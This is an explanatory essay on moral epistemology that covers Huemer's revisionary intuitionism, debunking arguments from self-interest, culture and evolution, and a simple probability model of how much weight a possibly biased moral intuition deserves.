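# Discounting moral intuitions that self-interest, culture or evolution would explain

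## What is a moral intuition, and how can its origin count against it?

Moral philosophers routinely test a theory by asking whether its verdicts seem right to people. In one case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think it is permissible for the bystander to turn it. Most people also think it is wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop the same trolley. Philosophers call such reactions moral intuitions, and they disagree about how much these intuitions prove.

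Revisionary intuitionism is a position in moral epistemology, the study of how anyone could know a moral claim. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, Huemer (2008) argues that all moral knowledge ultimately rests on intuitions, but that intuitions open to known biases deserve less weight, even if this means substantially revising common morality. This report focuses mainly on biases from self-interest, culture and evolution. Earlier intuitionists were mostly conservative. W. D. Ross, the most influential of them, took the ordinary person's main moral convictions to be "knowledge from the start" that didn't need philosophers' approval.

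### What an intuition is

On Huemer's preferred account, a person has a moral intuition when a moral claim seems true to them on thinking about it, before any reasoning from other claims. This differs from believing the claim, because a person can have either without the other. For example, a basic axiom of early set theory, roughly that every condition picks out a set of things that meet it, still seems right to people who know that it leads to contradictions. Bedke gives a moral parallel in *Intuitionism in Ethics*, the Stanford Encyclopedia's 2026 entry. Act consequentialists hold that the right act is whichever has the best outcome. Many of them probably still have the intuition that it is wrong to take a healthy person's organs without consent to save five others, even though they don't believe it.

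A rival account treats intuitions as beliefs justified by understanding alone. Anyone who understands the claim that 2 is less than 3, for example, is justified in believing it without any further premise. Robert Audi and Russ Shafer-Landau, two contemporary intuitionists, extend this to ethics. They call a proposition self-evident if an adequate understanding of it is enough to justify believing it. Ross had already treated the duty to keep promises as self-evident. Self-evident claims need not be obvious. In Audi's example, it takes a moment's thought to see that a grandmother can give birth to her own grandchild.

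This account has difficulty explaining why understanding should be enough. The meanings of the words explain it in the case of "a vixen is female", but substantive moral claims don't look true by definition. Bedke reports that most recent intuitionists avoid relying on self-evidence, and Huemer says that either account would serve his purposes. The seeming account makes discounting easier to picture, though. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal to someone who has measured them, but that person stops relying on how they look. A moral intuition could likewise persist after the person who has it stops trusting it.

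Both accounts are narrower than ordinary usage. Some psychologists call any sudden feeling of like or dislike an "intuition", whereas Huemer excludes emotions because he thinks they do not represent anything as true. The philosopher Antti Kauppinen disagrees. He thinks that indignation, for instance, presents an act as unjust much as vision presents an apple as green.

### Why treat intuitions as evidence?

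The usual argument starts from perception. If an apple looks green, that is reason enough to believe it is green, unless something suggests a problem with the light or the eyes. Huemer calls the general rule phenomenal conservatism: if it seems to you that p, and you believe p on that basis, then your belief has some justification, which other evidence can defeat. Bedke notes that this rule would justify the beliefs of someone whom an evil demon was systematically deceiving, and philosophers who think justification requires a reliable process will want more than a seeming.

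There are also few alternatives to relying on intuitions. R. M. Hare, a twentieth-century utilitarian, hoped to derive ethics from "logic and the facts" alone. Lenman (2015), in *Scepticism about Intuition*, doubts that anyone can do this and observes that critics of intuition tend to rely on intuitions of their own. Peter Singer, for example, attacks the reliance on intuitions in ethics and defends utilitarianism as better reasoned, but grants that his view may rest on the thought that five deaths are worse than one, which he calls a rational intuition. Lenman sees this as giving one's own intuitions a more respectable name than other people's.

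Huemer is a moral realist, so he takes intuitions to be evidence of moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. If torturing puppies is wrong, it is wrong however people feel about it. Everyone could therefore have the intuition that an act is wrong when it is in fact permissible. When we see an apple, we know that a causal connection between the apple and the eye links how the apple looks to how it is. Huemer suggests that in intuition the mind grasps abstract objects, but he concedes that what links intuitions to moral truths is controversial. Much of the worry about the origins of intuitions arises from this uncertainty.

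Philosophers rarely rest a conclusion on one intuition. They use reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting both principles and judgments about cases until they fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. John Rawls made the method famous, adapting an idea that Nelson Goodman had applied to logic.

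Coherence alone does not always determine which intuition to give up, as one of Huemer's examples shows. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond in front of them, but not seriously wrong to give nothing to famine relief. They also think that how conspicuous someone's suffering is has no bearing on the duty to help. If conspicuousness explains the difference between the first two reactions, as the philosopher Peter Unger argues, then the three intuitions conflict, and dropping any one of them would resolve the conflict. Huemer would expect reflective equilibrium to favor whichever change disturbs common opinion least, but information about where each intuition came from might favor a different one.

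### The debunking argument

A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unjustified because an off-track influence explains it. An off-track influence is a cause that would produce the belief whether or not it were true. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form:

- Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
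- Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

The simplest instance is someone who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. A more familiar one is a doting mother who admires whatever her son does, and would have admired the opposite just as much. For moral intuitions, we need to add to the schema that S believes p because p seems true, and that X explains why it seems true.

Both premises are harder to establish than they look. Every belief has some irrelevant causes in its history. If Einstein had had more musical talent, he might never have taken up physics, but that doesn't discredit relativity. The causal premise therefore has to mean that X rules out any process that would track the truth. It must also not apply to cases where someone first adopted a belief for a bad reason but now holds it for good ones.

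Debunkers often support the epistemic premise by pointing out that the best explanation of a moral judgment does not assume that the judgment is true. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology* (2018), shows that this is not enough to support the premise. You are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise does not help explain why you believe it. In Sinclair's moral example, a man named Jones is torturing someone. I judge his act wrong because it causes unwanted agony, and the explanation of my judgment need mention only the agony and my evolved capacity for moral judgment. But if the agony is what makes the act wrong, then had the act not been wrong, there would have been no agony and I would not have condemned it. My judgment therefore tracks the moral truth, even though that truth is not part of the explanation.

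Sinclair's reply assumes that agony does make acts wrong. He thinks this is legitimate because the burden of proof lies with the debunker, and for this purpose that seems right. A debunker has to give some reason to think that we could hold the belief even if it were false. This is easy in the case of the doting mother, since we can imagine her still admiring her son if he behaved badly. But nobody can vary the moral facts to see whether belief in a basic moral principle changes, so there the debunker has to argue less directly.

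Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (first published in 1874), put the burden of proof on the critic of an intuition. He argued that all beliefs have causes, so having a cause cannot discredit one. The critic also cannot demand proof that an intuition's causes tend to make it true, because the premises of that proof would be caused beliefs too, needing proofs of their own, and so on without end. The critic must instead show that these particular causes "are of a kind that tend to produce invalid beliefs". Sidgwick thought this might be possible for some ethical beliefs, but that no general account of how the moral faculty developed could show it for all of them.

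### What a successful argument takes away

The philosopher Richard Joyce illustrates how much a debunking argument can achieve with an example. Suppose one pill makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo and another makes them believe he lost. You have always believed he lost, but then you discover that someone once slipped you the "lost" pill. Joyce, quoted by Sinclair, says this discovery puts your belief "on the dubious list" but does not show it to be false. Napoleon did lose, so your belief is true, but the pill is still a reason to stop relying on it until you have looked the battle up.

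The epistemologist John Pollock distinguished two ways in which new information can defeat a justification. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the belief is false, such as a trustworthy history in which Napoleon wins the battle. An undercutting defeater, such as the discovery about the pill, is a reason to stop relying on the grounds for a belief, but is not itself evidence that the belief is false. Kahane calls this an undermining defeater. Matthew McGrath adds that a defeater can reduce the support a ground provides without removing it. Revisionary intuitionism depends on such partial defeat, because it involves giving intuitions less weight and seldom dismissing them outright.

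Lenman takes a moral case from an experiment by the psychologists Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt, who hypnotized people to feel disgust at a particular word. Suppose the word is "often", and you hear that somebody's brother often gives to charity. You feel uneasy about him and make up a reason to do with self-righteous do-gooders. If you were sensible, you would withdraw the criticism when you learned about the hypnosis. You would have learned that your unease was no evidence against him, but not that he is admirable.

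Kahane therefore calls debunking arguments purely negative. Undercutting the belief that p does not justify the belief that not-p, though it can make not-p better supported by comparison. Sometimes there is a debunking explanation for each side of a dispute. Undercutting alone would lead to suspended judgment, so revising common morality also requires other intuitions that are still in good standing. In the drowning child case, someone who undercuts the intuition about famine relief is left with the other two, which together imply that giving nothing is seriously wrong.

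### Is this the genetic fallacy?

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is normally a mistake, known as the genetic fallacy. Kahane gives the example of a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this explanation is correct, it does not count against Marx's theory, because he gave reasons for it that a critic has to answer.

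The skin disease would be relevant to whether Marx himself was justified in believing the theory, but that is a different question. A person can believe something for bad reasons even when there are good reasons to believe it. As long as reasons for a belief are available, we can examine them directly and ignore the biography.

In ethics, people tend to run out of reasons early. Asked why pain is bad in itself, most people can only say that it seems bad when they think about what pain is like. If a belief rests on intuition alone, debunking the intuition leaves the belief without support. It also leaves little reason to look for a new argument, since the intuition was the only ground for suspecting that the belief was true. A verdict about a single case might also follow from a general principle, such as Kant's Categorical Imperative. But Kahane argues that the principle doesn't provide independent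 support if philosophers came to accept it because it fitted verdicts like that one.

### Selective and global debunking

Selective debunking challenges some moral beliefs while keeping others. Kahane reports an example from the philosopher Tim Mulgan. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give its user any experience, and most philosophers treat our reluctance to plug in as a decisive objection to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Mulgan notes that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and that few of them are likely to go on to a career in philosophy. The consensus among philosophers may therefore partly reflect who stays in philosophy.

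Global debunking targets all moral beliefs, or all of them as realists understand them. Joyce defends an evolutionary version, and to illustrate it he changes the pill so that it gives people the concept of Napoleon itself. Random triggers in their surroundings then determine what they believe about him. All their beliefs about Napoleon become suspect, including those they would have used to check the others. Sharon Street's evolutionary argument is also global, but it targets moral realism rather than moral belief as such. Kahane mainly argues that selective evolutionary arguments cannot easily be kept separate from global ones, which would be a problem for anyone who hopes to discount only a few intuitions.

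Even the global argument may be less ambitious than it first appears. Joyce (2013), in *Irrealism and the Genealogy of Morals*, describes the most promising appeal to the origins of morality as a modest attempt to shift the burden of proof. Sidgwick had put that burden on critics of intuitions, and Joyce wants to move it to the people who trust them.

### Earlier filters

Sidgwick also proposed four tests for telling a real intuition from an imitation. A proposition that seems self-evident has the highest certainty available if its terms are clear and precise, it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, it is consistent with the other propositions one accepts in this way, and other competent judges do not deny it. Under the second test he gave two warnings that anticipate later worries about self-interest and culture. "Whatever we desire we are apt to pronounce desirable," he wrote,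 and opinions we hear often enough come to seem self-evident even when they are not. People see at a glance what etiquette requires, as clearly as they see what is right, although etiquette has no authority except custom. He suspected that our own moral code contains a similar element.

Sidgwick thought few moral propositions would pass these tests. He went through the maxims of common-sense morality and found that people generally accept them only while they are vague. Once the maxims are made precise, either they are no longer self-evident or people no longer agree on them. One proposition he thought would pass is that the good of any one person matters as much as the good of any other. He used this and similar propositions to argue for utilitarianism, so his intuitionism already led him to revise common-sense morality.

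In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) allows only considered judgments into reflective equilibrium. He excludes those that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. These criteria mostly concern the circumstances of judging, so a calm, confident judgment by someone with nothing at stake is allowed even if that person's upbringing would have produced it whether or not it was true. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* (2022), argue that the method does not need any such pre-selection.

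In a passage that Kahane quotes, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp proposes asking three questions about any evaluative intuition: whether it is a product of one's upbringing, whether one has adopted it on the authority of society or of someone else, and whether it rests on one's own likes and dislikes. Crisp believes that the principle that it is rational to pursue one's own interest passes this test better than any other. Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter reply that evolution would have made us care more about our own pain and death than about other people's, whether or not we have any special reason to. Crisp does not ask about evolution, and adding that question casts doubt on the principle he trusted most.

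## What does revisionary intuitionism tell us to do?

In his 2008 paper, Huemer opposes the long-standing association of intuitionism with common-sense morality. Ross drew up a short list of prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. They include keeping promises, showing gratitude, improving oneself and not injuring others. Ross offers no formula for cases where two of them conflict, so the person has to judge which is more pressing. H. A. Prichard, in *Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?* (1912), was at least as conservative. He observed that people start to doubt a duty when they notice how far it goes against their interests, and then want someone to prove it to them. He called this demand illegitimate because we can only apprehend an obligation directly. Prichard thus held that self-interest makes people doubt sound moral convictions, while Huemer worries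 that it has also produced some unsound ones.

Huemer thinks the alliance looks natural at first, and he reconstructs the reasoning as follows. If my intuitions are evidence about morality, so are other people's, unless I have reason to think mine are more reliable. I should therefore start from what seems right to most people, which is common-sense morality. Some of those beliefs will conflict, so I make the smallest change that removes the conflict, considering how many beliefs I would have to give up and how strongly each one seems true. Philosophers argue this way when they reject a theory because its verdict on some case seems more clearly wrong than the theory seemed right. The result is usually close to Ross's list.

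In his 2005 book *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer wrote that very clear and firm intuitions should take precedence over weak or wavering ones. In the 2008 paper he adds that strength cannot be the only measure. This matters because a bias may be what makes an intuition strong.

The contrast with Ross is less sharp than it looks, however. In his review of *Ethical Intuitionism*, McNaughton (2006) points out that Ross claimed to know only the basic prima facie duties. Ross thought a judgment about what to do in a particular case was at most probable opinion. He could therefore give up any verdict about a trolley or a drowning child without giving up anything he claimed to know. Huemer is willing to doubt the general duties as well.

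### Four grounds for doubt

Huemer sets out four challenges to intuition and tries to make each as strong as a skeptic would.

The first is incoherence. The drowning child and famine relief are one example, and Unger found stranger ones by comparing people's reactions to a long series of imagined cases. When someone will suffer a serious loss, people apparently find it harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person, and harder to justify speeding an object up than slowing it down. Unger thinks these distinctions are silly and that we should correct the intuitions that depend on them. But in the famine case, Singer and Unger would have us accept that keeping most of one's income is morally comparable to murder, which is also hard to believe. A skeptic can argue that if every way of resolving a conflict between intuitions is this hard to believe, and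 such conflicts are common, perhaps we should stop trusting intuitions altogether.

The second challenge is cultural. Most people in the West today regard polygamy, slavery and infanticide as clearly wrong, but many societies have practiced them. Huemer cites a dataset in which 1,045 societies have at least occasional polygamy and only 186 are exclusively monogamous. These figures describe practices rather than intuitions, but he finds it hard to believe that people would keep up a practice that struck most of them as wrong. The inference is weaker for slavery than for polygamy, since the existence of slavery is little evidence of how it seemed to the slaves. Still, many of our intuitions would probably have been different if we had been born elsewhere. A relativist can accept this, but a realist has to explain why being born here rather than elsewhere would lead anyone to the truth.

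One might answer that the West has had centuries of moral philosophy to correct its mistakes. Street replies that reflection only tests some evaluative judgments against others, so if they are all contaminated, the tests are too. Huemer thinks agreement among many intuitions can partly overcome this problem.

The third challenge comes from biology. Most people find it plausible that we owe far more to our own children than to other people's, that loyalty to one's own society is a virtue, and that human interests count for vastly more than animal interests. Many also think that incest is wrong even between informed, consenting adults, and that promiscuity is worse in women than in men. We can easily explain why natural selection would have favored people who believed these claims, but it is difficult to explain why the claims should be true.

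Huemer thinks an evolutionary origin gives us more reason to distrust beliefs about values than beliefs about facts, such as those we get from eyesight, which also evolved. Whatever an animal wants, it will usually do better if it is right about where the predators are. But values influence what it wants, and selection favors wanting whatever leads to more surviving descendants, whether or not that is good.

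Finally, people have personal biases. Someone who rejects the distinction between killing and letting die may feel obliged to give away a lot of money, and someone who decides that animals matter may have to give up favorite foods, so both have a motive to find the opposite view intuitive. Emotions can interfere even when no interests are at stake, as they do when people who will never face capital punishment argue about it. Huemer compares this to jury selection. Courts exclude the defendant's friends and enemies, and they exclude rape victims from juries in rape trials. They do this without proof that these particular people would judge badly, because the risk that they would is enough to make relying on them unreasonable.

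### Biases that push in a known direction

Huemer uses these challenges to work out which intuitions to trust, whereas a skeptic concludes from them that we should give up on moral knowledge. We could do little to correct for the biases if they affected every intuition equally and distorted them at random, but each one pushes in a predictable direction. Evolution would lead us to approve of things that spread our genes, culture to approve of what our own society does, and self-interest to approve of ourselves and whatever benefits us. Emotion would lead us to approve of what we feel good about and condemn what we feel bad about. If an intuition doesn't point in the direction a bias would push it, we can't discount it as a product of that bias.

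We would reason similarly about a faulty bathroom scale. If the scale is off by a random amount each time, we can put little trust in any reading. If we know that its only fault is to read too heavy, we should doubt a reading that puts someone over a weight limit, but we can trust that a person who reads under the limit really is under it. In the same way, a bias toward one's own family cannot explain the intuition that a judge must not show leniency to his own son.

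This answers only one objection to the intuition about the judge. Legal culture might have produced it, and there may be biases that nobody has listed yet. The argument also works better for some influences than for others. Evolution, culture and self-interest each favor particular contents, so we can compare an intuition's content with what we would expect from the bias. Emotion has no fixed content, so we would expect it to produce a moral verdict that matches whatever a person feels strongly about.

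That causes trouble for one of Huemer's own examples. In a later restatement on his blog, Huemer says that none of the four challenges makes us doubt that it is wrong to torture people for fun. But most people feel horror at torture, and that horror would push them toward the same verdict. To protect this intuition, Huemer needs to say that people are horrified because they see that torture is wrong, and don't just think it wrong because they are horrified. That may well be true, but we can't tell from the verdict, which would be the same either way.

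### Why the evidence need not be moral

Many philosophers, including Huemer, hold that purely factual premises never establish a moral conclusion. This might seem to mean that facts about evolution or history can't help us decide which moral beliefs to give up.

He answers by distinguishing rebutting from undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater for the intuition that incest is wrong would have to support the claim that incest is permissible. That is a moral claim, so for an intuitionist its support must come from other moral intuitions. An undercutting defeater need not support any moral claim. Suppose I learn that I would think incest wrong whatever the moral truth was, because natural selection gave my ancestors an aversion to it. That is a reason to stop relying on the intuition, even though it contains no moral claim.

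This reply works better for culture, biology and self-interest than for incoherence. Unger objects that conspicuousness affects our judgments about whom to help, but his objection assumes that conspicuousness doesn't matter morally, which is itself a moral intuition. Huemer makes the same point about Singer's appeal to distance. Moral assumptions can also be less obvious. As Sinclair's example of Jones the torturer showed, whether a judgment tracks the truth may depend on what makes acts wrong.

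### The four rules

The practical result is a set of rules for screening intuitions before anyone builds a theory on them. In the version of the paper that Huemer has posted there are four:

1. Look for a substantial body of intuitions that fit together well, and don't put great weight on any single one. This excludes the common practice of refuting a whole theory with one striking case.
2. Avoid intuitions that only a minority of people have, that are peculiar to one's own culture, or that approve of its practices and condemn those of other societies. A modern American's sense that polygamy is wrong would fail this test.
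3. Distrust intuitions in favor of specific kinds of behavior that would tend to promote reproduction, particularly if they don't fit with other intuitions. The feeling that female promiscuity is worse than male promiscuity is an example.
4. Distrust intuitions that favor oneself over other people, such as a rich person's sense of being unusually deserving.

The rules about culture and reproduction apply to different intuitions. If people everywhere find incest wrong, that intuition isn't peculiar to one culture, but they may agree only because they all inherited the same aversion. Wide agreement therefore isn't enough to make an intuition trustworthy. A local food taboo, on the other hand, may come from upbringing without helping anyone reproduce.

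None of the four rules mentions emotion, although Huemer's discussion of personal bias relies heavily on it. *Kritika intuicionismu a Huemerův pokus o jeho revizi* (Chudárková 2020), a Czech study of Huemer's view, reports a fifth rule from the journal version of the paper, which tells us to distrust intuitions that correspond to strong emotions about the situation. The list needs this rule because Huemer says that an ethical system built by following his precepts will be immune from the skeptical challenges, which would not be true if the precepts left out one of the influences he had just described. Even with five rules, "immune" seems too strong. Most of the rules tell us to distrust an intuition, not to discard it, so some bias will remain.

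### An example: infanticide

Huemer finds his method already in use in Singer's discussion of infanticide. Singer argued that abortion is permissible because a fetus has no right to life. An obvious objection is that newborns would have no right to life by the same criteria, so his argument would also permit killing them, which seems plainly unacceptable. Singer accepted this implication, with qualifications, and questioned the intuition against it.

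He gave three reasons for suspicion. There are good evolutionary reasons for us to feel protective toward human babies. Babies are also small, helpless and sometimes cute, which affects our emotions. Other societies accepted the killing of deformed infants, as did Plato, Aristotle and Seneca, so our horror at it may be a product of our own culture. Huemer concludes that the intuition is an especially strong candidate for being a product of bias.

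Huemer does not apply his rules to the case one at a time, but doing so gives a more mixed result. The rule about culture counts against the intuition, though how much depends on exactly what the intuition is. The philosophers Singer mentions endorsed killing deformed infants. This suggests that an absolute ban on infanticide is culturally specific, but it is weaker evidence that only our culture objects to killing a healthy baby.

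The rule about reproduction also counts against the intuition that infanticide is wrong, since parents who protected their babies left more descendants. But this evolutionary explanation is a little hard to combine with the cultural one, because if everyone inherited the same protective instinct, it can't explain why some societies forbid infanticide and others allow it. Someone who wants to use both could say that people everywhere feel protective, and that culture determines when they may override the feeling.

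Self-interest gives us no reason to doubt the intuition that infanticide is wrong, because the people who condemn it are not newborns and so are not protecting themselves. If anything, discounting self-interested intuitions would make us wary when a parent who did not want to raise the child finds infanticide permissible.

The intuition that infanticide is wrong fits well with others, such as the thought that helpless people have a special claim on our protection. It fits less well with the belief that late abortion is permissible, at least for someone who also believes that birth makes no difference to what kind of being the child is. People will disagree about which of these sets of intuitions is larger or more secure. Either way, the rule implies that this intuition alone shouldn't be enough to defeat an otherwise acceptable theory.

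Huemer leaves aside whether Singer's account of the right to life is correct, and says only that a conflict with the intuition against infanticide is not a strong reason to reject a theory. This weakens an objection to Singer's view, but he still needs positive support to show that infanticide is sometimes permissible. One possible source is a principle that the philosopher Michael Tooley defended in 1972, on which a being has a right to something only if it is capable of desiring it. Critics can test that principle against other cases, including people who are temporarily unconscious. If it fails, Singer's conclusion loses that support, even if the intuition against infanticide is suspect.

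### How doubt leads to revision

Huemer thinks that sexual morality is the area most in need of revision, because several signs of bias appear there together. People have strong feelings about it, and their views tend to follow local custom. Americans have judged prostitution much more harshly than people did in modern Japan, homosexuality more harshly than in ancient Greece, and polygamy more harshly than in imperial China. Where attitudes are similar everywhere, as with incest, evolution can often explain them. Huemer concludes that we should probably reject more or less all of conventional sexual morality, except what follows from general principles of benevolence and respect for others. He thinks the traditional bans on activities between consenting adults are probably unjustifiable prejudices.

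Undercutting alone would lead us to suspend judgment about polygamy. Huemer concludes that it is permissible because he also assumes, reasonably, that an act is permissible unless there is a reason against it. He adds that we must still examine any specific arguments for the traditional bans. His method only prevents people from treating their initial opposition as serious evidence.

If we assume that acts are permissible unless something counts against them, revisionary intuitionism is more effective against prohibitions than against permissions. For example, if we discount the common intuition that it is fine to spend money on luxuries while others starve, we still cannot conclude by default that such spending is wrong.

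Huemer is more cautious outside sexual morality. He says it is less clear that the correct views about justice and individual rights are so far from common sense. But he thinks utilitarianism and ethical egoism, the view that people ought to do whatever is best for themselves, have a better chance under his method than under the traditional one. This is partly because he gives special weight to formal intuitions, which constrain how moral judgments fit together and seem unlikely to result from any of the biases.

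In a blog post restating revisionary intuitionism, Huemer describes how a utilitarian could use it. The utilitarian would argue that the most reliable intuitions all fit with utilitarianism, that each rival theory conflicts with at least one of them, and that culture and evolution would explain the intuitions behind the rivals. Huemer calls this the most reasonable case for utilitarianism, and much better than declaring that intuitions are bad and accepting every strange implication. He writes that on some days he feels sympathetic to it, until he remembers cases like the doctor who kills a patient to harvest the organs.

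The intuition about the doctor concerns a single concrete case and arouses strong emotion, so under his method we should treat it with caution. Yet it still holds him back. This is consistent, because being cautious about an intuition doesn't require dismissing it. But two people could follow the same rules and reach opposite conclusions about utilitarianism, depending on how much weight they still gave the intuition about the doctor.

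### Can only a realist speak of bias?

Huemer claims that the main alternatives to realism cannot support this kind of revision. He defines a bias as an illegitimate influence that leads our thinking away from the moral truth. If there is no moral truth apart from our attitudes, there is nothing for a bias to lead us away from. A cultural relativist can fix inconsistencies in a society's norms, and a subjectivist can do the same for personal attitudes, but both should end up with views close to the ones they started with.

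In *Singer's Unstable Metaethics*, Huemer turns this argument against Singer, who once leaned toward non-cognitivism, the view that moral statements express feelings or commands and cannot be true or false. Singer at that time wanted to say that distance is morally irrelevant and that our intuitions are biased when distance affects them. But Huemer argues that if moral relevance consists in affecting our attitudes, then distance is relevant, because it affects them. He notes that Singer has since come to accept intuitionism.

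Non-cognitivists have replies. A reader of the blog version points out that Singer followed Hare, for whom a moral judgment commits the speaker to a general principle. Someone who insists on saving the child in the pond may then be committed to helping distant children as well, whatever they feel about them. People also have attitudes toward their own attitudes, such as wishing they enjoyed Shakespeare more, so they can regard one of their own reactions as a distortion. Lenman, in *Ethics and Perception*, a response to Huemer's 2005 book, likewise argues that there are credible positions between realism and skepticism.

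A realist need not accept Huemer's view that moral facts are fundamentally different from all other facts. Schroeder (2009), in *Huemer's Clarkeanism*, defends a form of reductive realism, on which moral properties have some correct analysis in non-moral terms. He sees nothing in this view that rules out an intuitionist account of moral knowledge. Like Huemer, reductive realists believe in moral truths that our attitudes can get wrong, so they can speak of bias in the same way.

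### Doubts about the method

Chudárková considers the rules the best part of Huemer's view, but doubts that they have much to do with intuitionism. She argues that without its realism and the idea of privileged foundations, the view is a version of reflective equilibrium in which we revise a basic stock of intuitions as evidence comes in. McNaughton, an intuitionist, had already described the method of Huemer's 2005 book as reflective equilibrium.

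Revisionary intuitionism is close to reflective equilibrium. Huemer criticizes a narrow form of reflective equilibrium, in which people weigh intuitions only by their number and strength. A wider form also considers background theories, and these can include theories about where intuitions come from. Huemer adds an account of how such theories should change which intuitions we trust. A belief's fit with our other beliefs is not enough to justify it, because it might fit well only because the same bias produced them all.

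A more practical worry is that people may not be able to apply the rules to themselves. Cameron (2014) argues that powerful social forces impair our ability to tell mistaken intuitions from sound ones. Chudárková adds that we can't observe the processes behind our intuitions and that we often make up reasons for what we already believe. Huemer's rules partly avoid this problem because they mostly concern an intuition's content. I can notice that a judgment favors my own country without looking inward, but I still need to know which intuitions other cultures share and be honest about what I stand to gain.

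We should also be careful not to find bias mainly in our opponents. In his 2005 book, Huemer attributed other philosophers' rejection of intuitionism partly to bias and cynicism. Schroeder objected that you need much more than a view's seeming false to you before you can call its holder biased. By the same standard, we should discount a moral intuition only if we have evidence, beyond our disagreement with it, of an influence that would have produced it.

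Even with such evidence, the rules leave open how far to discount an intuition. Huemer says intuitions that are controversial or easy to explain as products of bias have "relatively little evidential value", while widely shared ones that are not plausibly prejudices have much more. He doesn't say how strong the evidence of bias must be before an intuition loses most of its value, or how many weak intuitions would outweigh a strong one that is under suspicion.

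## How much weight should a suspect intuition lose?

A simple probability model can give a rough idea of how far to discount a suspect intuition. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates of how biased anyone is.

### One person's verdict

Suppose rent control seems unjust to a landlord, whose income gives her an interest in that answer. Let b be the probability that this interest determines her verdict, so that rent control would seem unjust to her whether or not it was. Otherwise, she judges the question on its merits and gets it right with probability r.

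If rent control really is unjust, she could come to think so either because the bias fixed her verdict or because she escaped it and judged correctly. The total probability is b + (1 − b)r. If rent control is not unjust, she could still think it was, either through bias or through an honest mistake, and the total is b + (1 − b)(1 − r). Dividing the first total by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable her verdict is if the claim is true than if it is false:

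(b + (1 − b)r) / (b + (1 − b)(1 − r))

We multiply our earlier odds by this ratio to get the odds we should hold after hearing her verdict. In the table, r is 0.8 and the earlier odds are even.

| Probability of bias (b) | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the claim is true, after her verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1.07 | 52% |

As b rises, the ratio falls toward 1 but never below it. So the landlord's verdict can become worthless as evidence that rent control is unjust without ever becoming evidence that it is just. This is why learning about a bias gives us an undercutting defeater rather than a rebutting one.

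The table also shows why partial influence lowers confidence without removing it. Kahane's schema requires an off-track process that excludes any truth-tracking influence, so b is 1 in the model. Suspicions about moral intuitions are usually weaker than that. If b is 0.5, there is an even chance that the landlord's interest played no part, so her verdict is still some evidence. The figures are the same if every landlord first judges the merits and self-interest then reverses half of the verdicts that would have gone against it.

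Now suppose that rent control seems just to her. Her interest can't have fixed this verdict, so she must have judged the merits. The factor (1 − b) appears in both probabilities and cancels, leaving a ratio of r/(1 − r), which is 4 whatever b is. For the same reason, family bias gives no ground for discounting the intuition that a judge must not be lenient to his own son. In this model, a verdict against one's own interest gets exactly as much weight as a disinterested person's, although it might deserve more if people who resist a bias also tend to be better judges.

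The ratio for a verdict in the bias's direction also cannot exceed 1/b, because the top of the fraction is at most 1 and the bottom is at least b. If there is an even chance that the landlord's interest fixed her verdict, the ratio is at most 2, however well she would have judged without it. Pointing out how carefully she normally thinks about politics therefore doesn't help her much.

Several suspect intuitions can together outweigh an unbiased one on the other side if their biases are independent. If b is 0.5 for each, it takes four, whose combined ratio of about 5 is just enough. If b is 0.9 for each, it takes twenty-two.

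### When many people agree

It matters a great deal whether the biases are independent. Suppose ten people all find rent control unjust, and that b is 0.5 for each of them. One is a landlord, another had libertarian parents, a third has a grudge against the mayor, and so on. If these biases are independent, we can multiply the ten ratios of 1.5 to get about 58, which would raise the probability that rent control is unjust from 50% to 98%.

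But suppose instead that all ten are landlords, and that owning property either fixes every landlord's verdict on this question or fixes none of them, with an even chance of each. Their unanimity then has a ratio of

(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8¹⁰) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰),

or about 1.1, which takes us from even odds to only 53%.

Ten landlords who agree are therefore weaker evidence than one landlord alone, whose ratio was 1.5. Ten people who each judge correctly 80% of the time would all be right only about 11% of the time, so without the bias we would expect some of them to dissent. When nobody does, the probability that the bias is operating rises from 50% to about 95%.

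*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes this effect with examples from archaeology, legal evidence and cryptographers' tests for prime numbers. It finds that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to reach. The same is true of the landlords. With no bias, ten unanimous verdicts would have a ratio of over a million. A 1% chance that one shared bias determined all of them reduces it to about 12.

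When we appeal to agreement, we need to ask whether the people who agree could share a bias. If a tenant would gain from rent control but still finds it unjust, that intuition has a ratio of 4, more than the ten landlords' intuitions combined. Huemer's preference for widely shared intuitions is sound to the extent that the people who share them differ in whatever might have misled them.

### Parfit on evolutionary explanations

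The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed two common attitudes to pain. People may prefer great agony in the distant future to a weaker pain soon, and they may prefer a pain that is already over to a lesser one still to come. Parfit thought both attitudes were irrational and had an obvious evolutionary explanation. But in a passage that Kahane quotes, Parfit says that such an explanation is "neutral" about whether an attitude is justified. The one exception he allows is that the explanation undermines the argument that an attitude is probably justified because we all have it, since we would all have it even if it were not justified.

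In the model, Parfit's exception is a shared bias with b close to 1. Everyone would then almost certainly agree whether or not the attitude is justified, so the likelihood ratio of their agreement is about 1. The agreement therefore leaves the odds about where other considerations had put them, which is why the explanation doesn't count against the attitude either.

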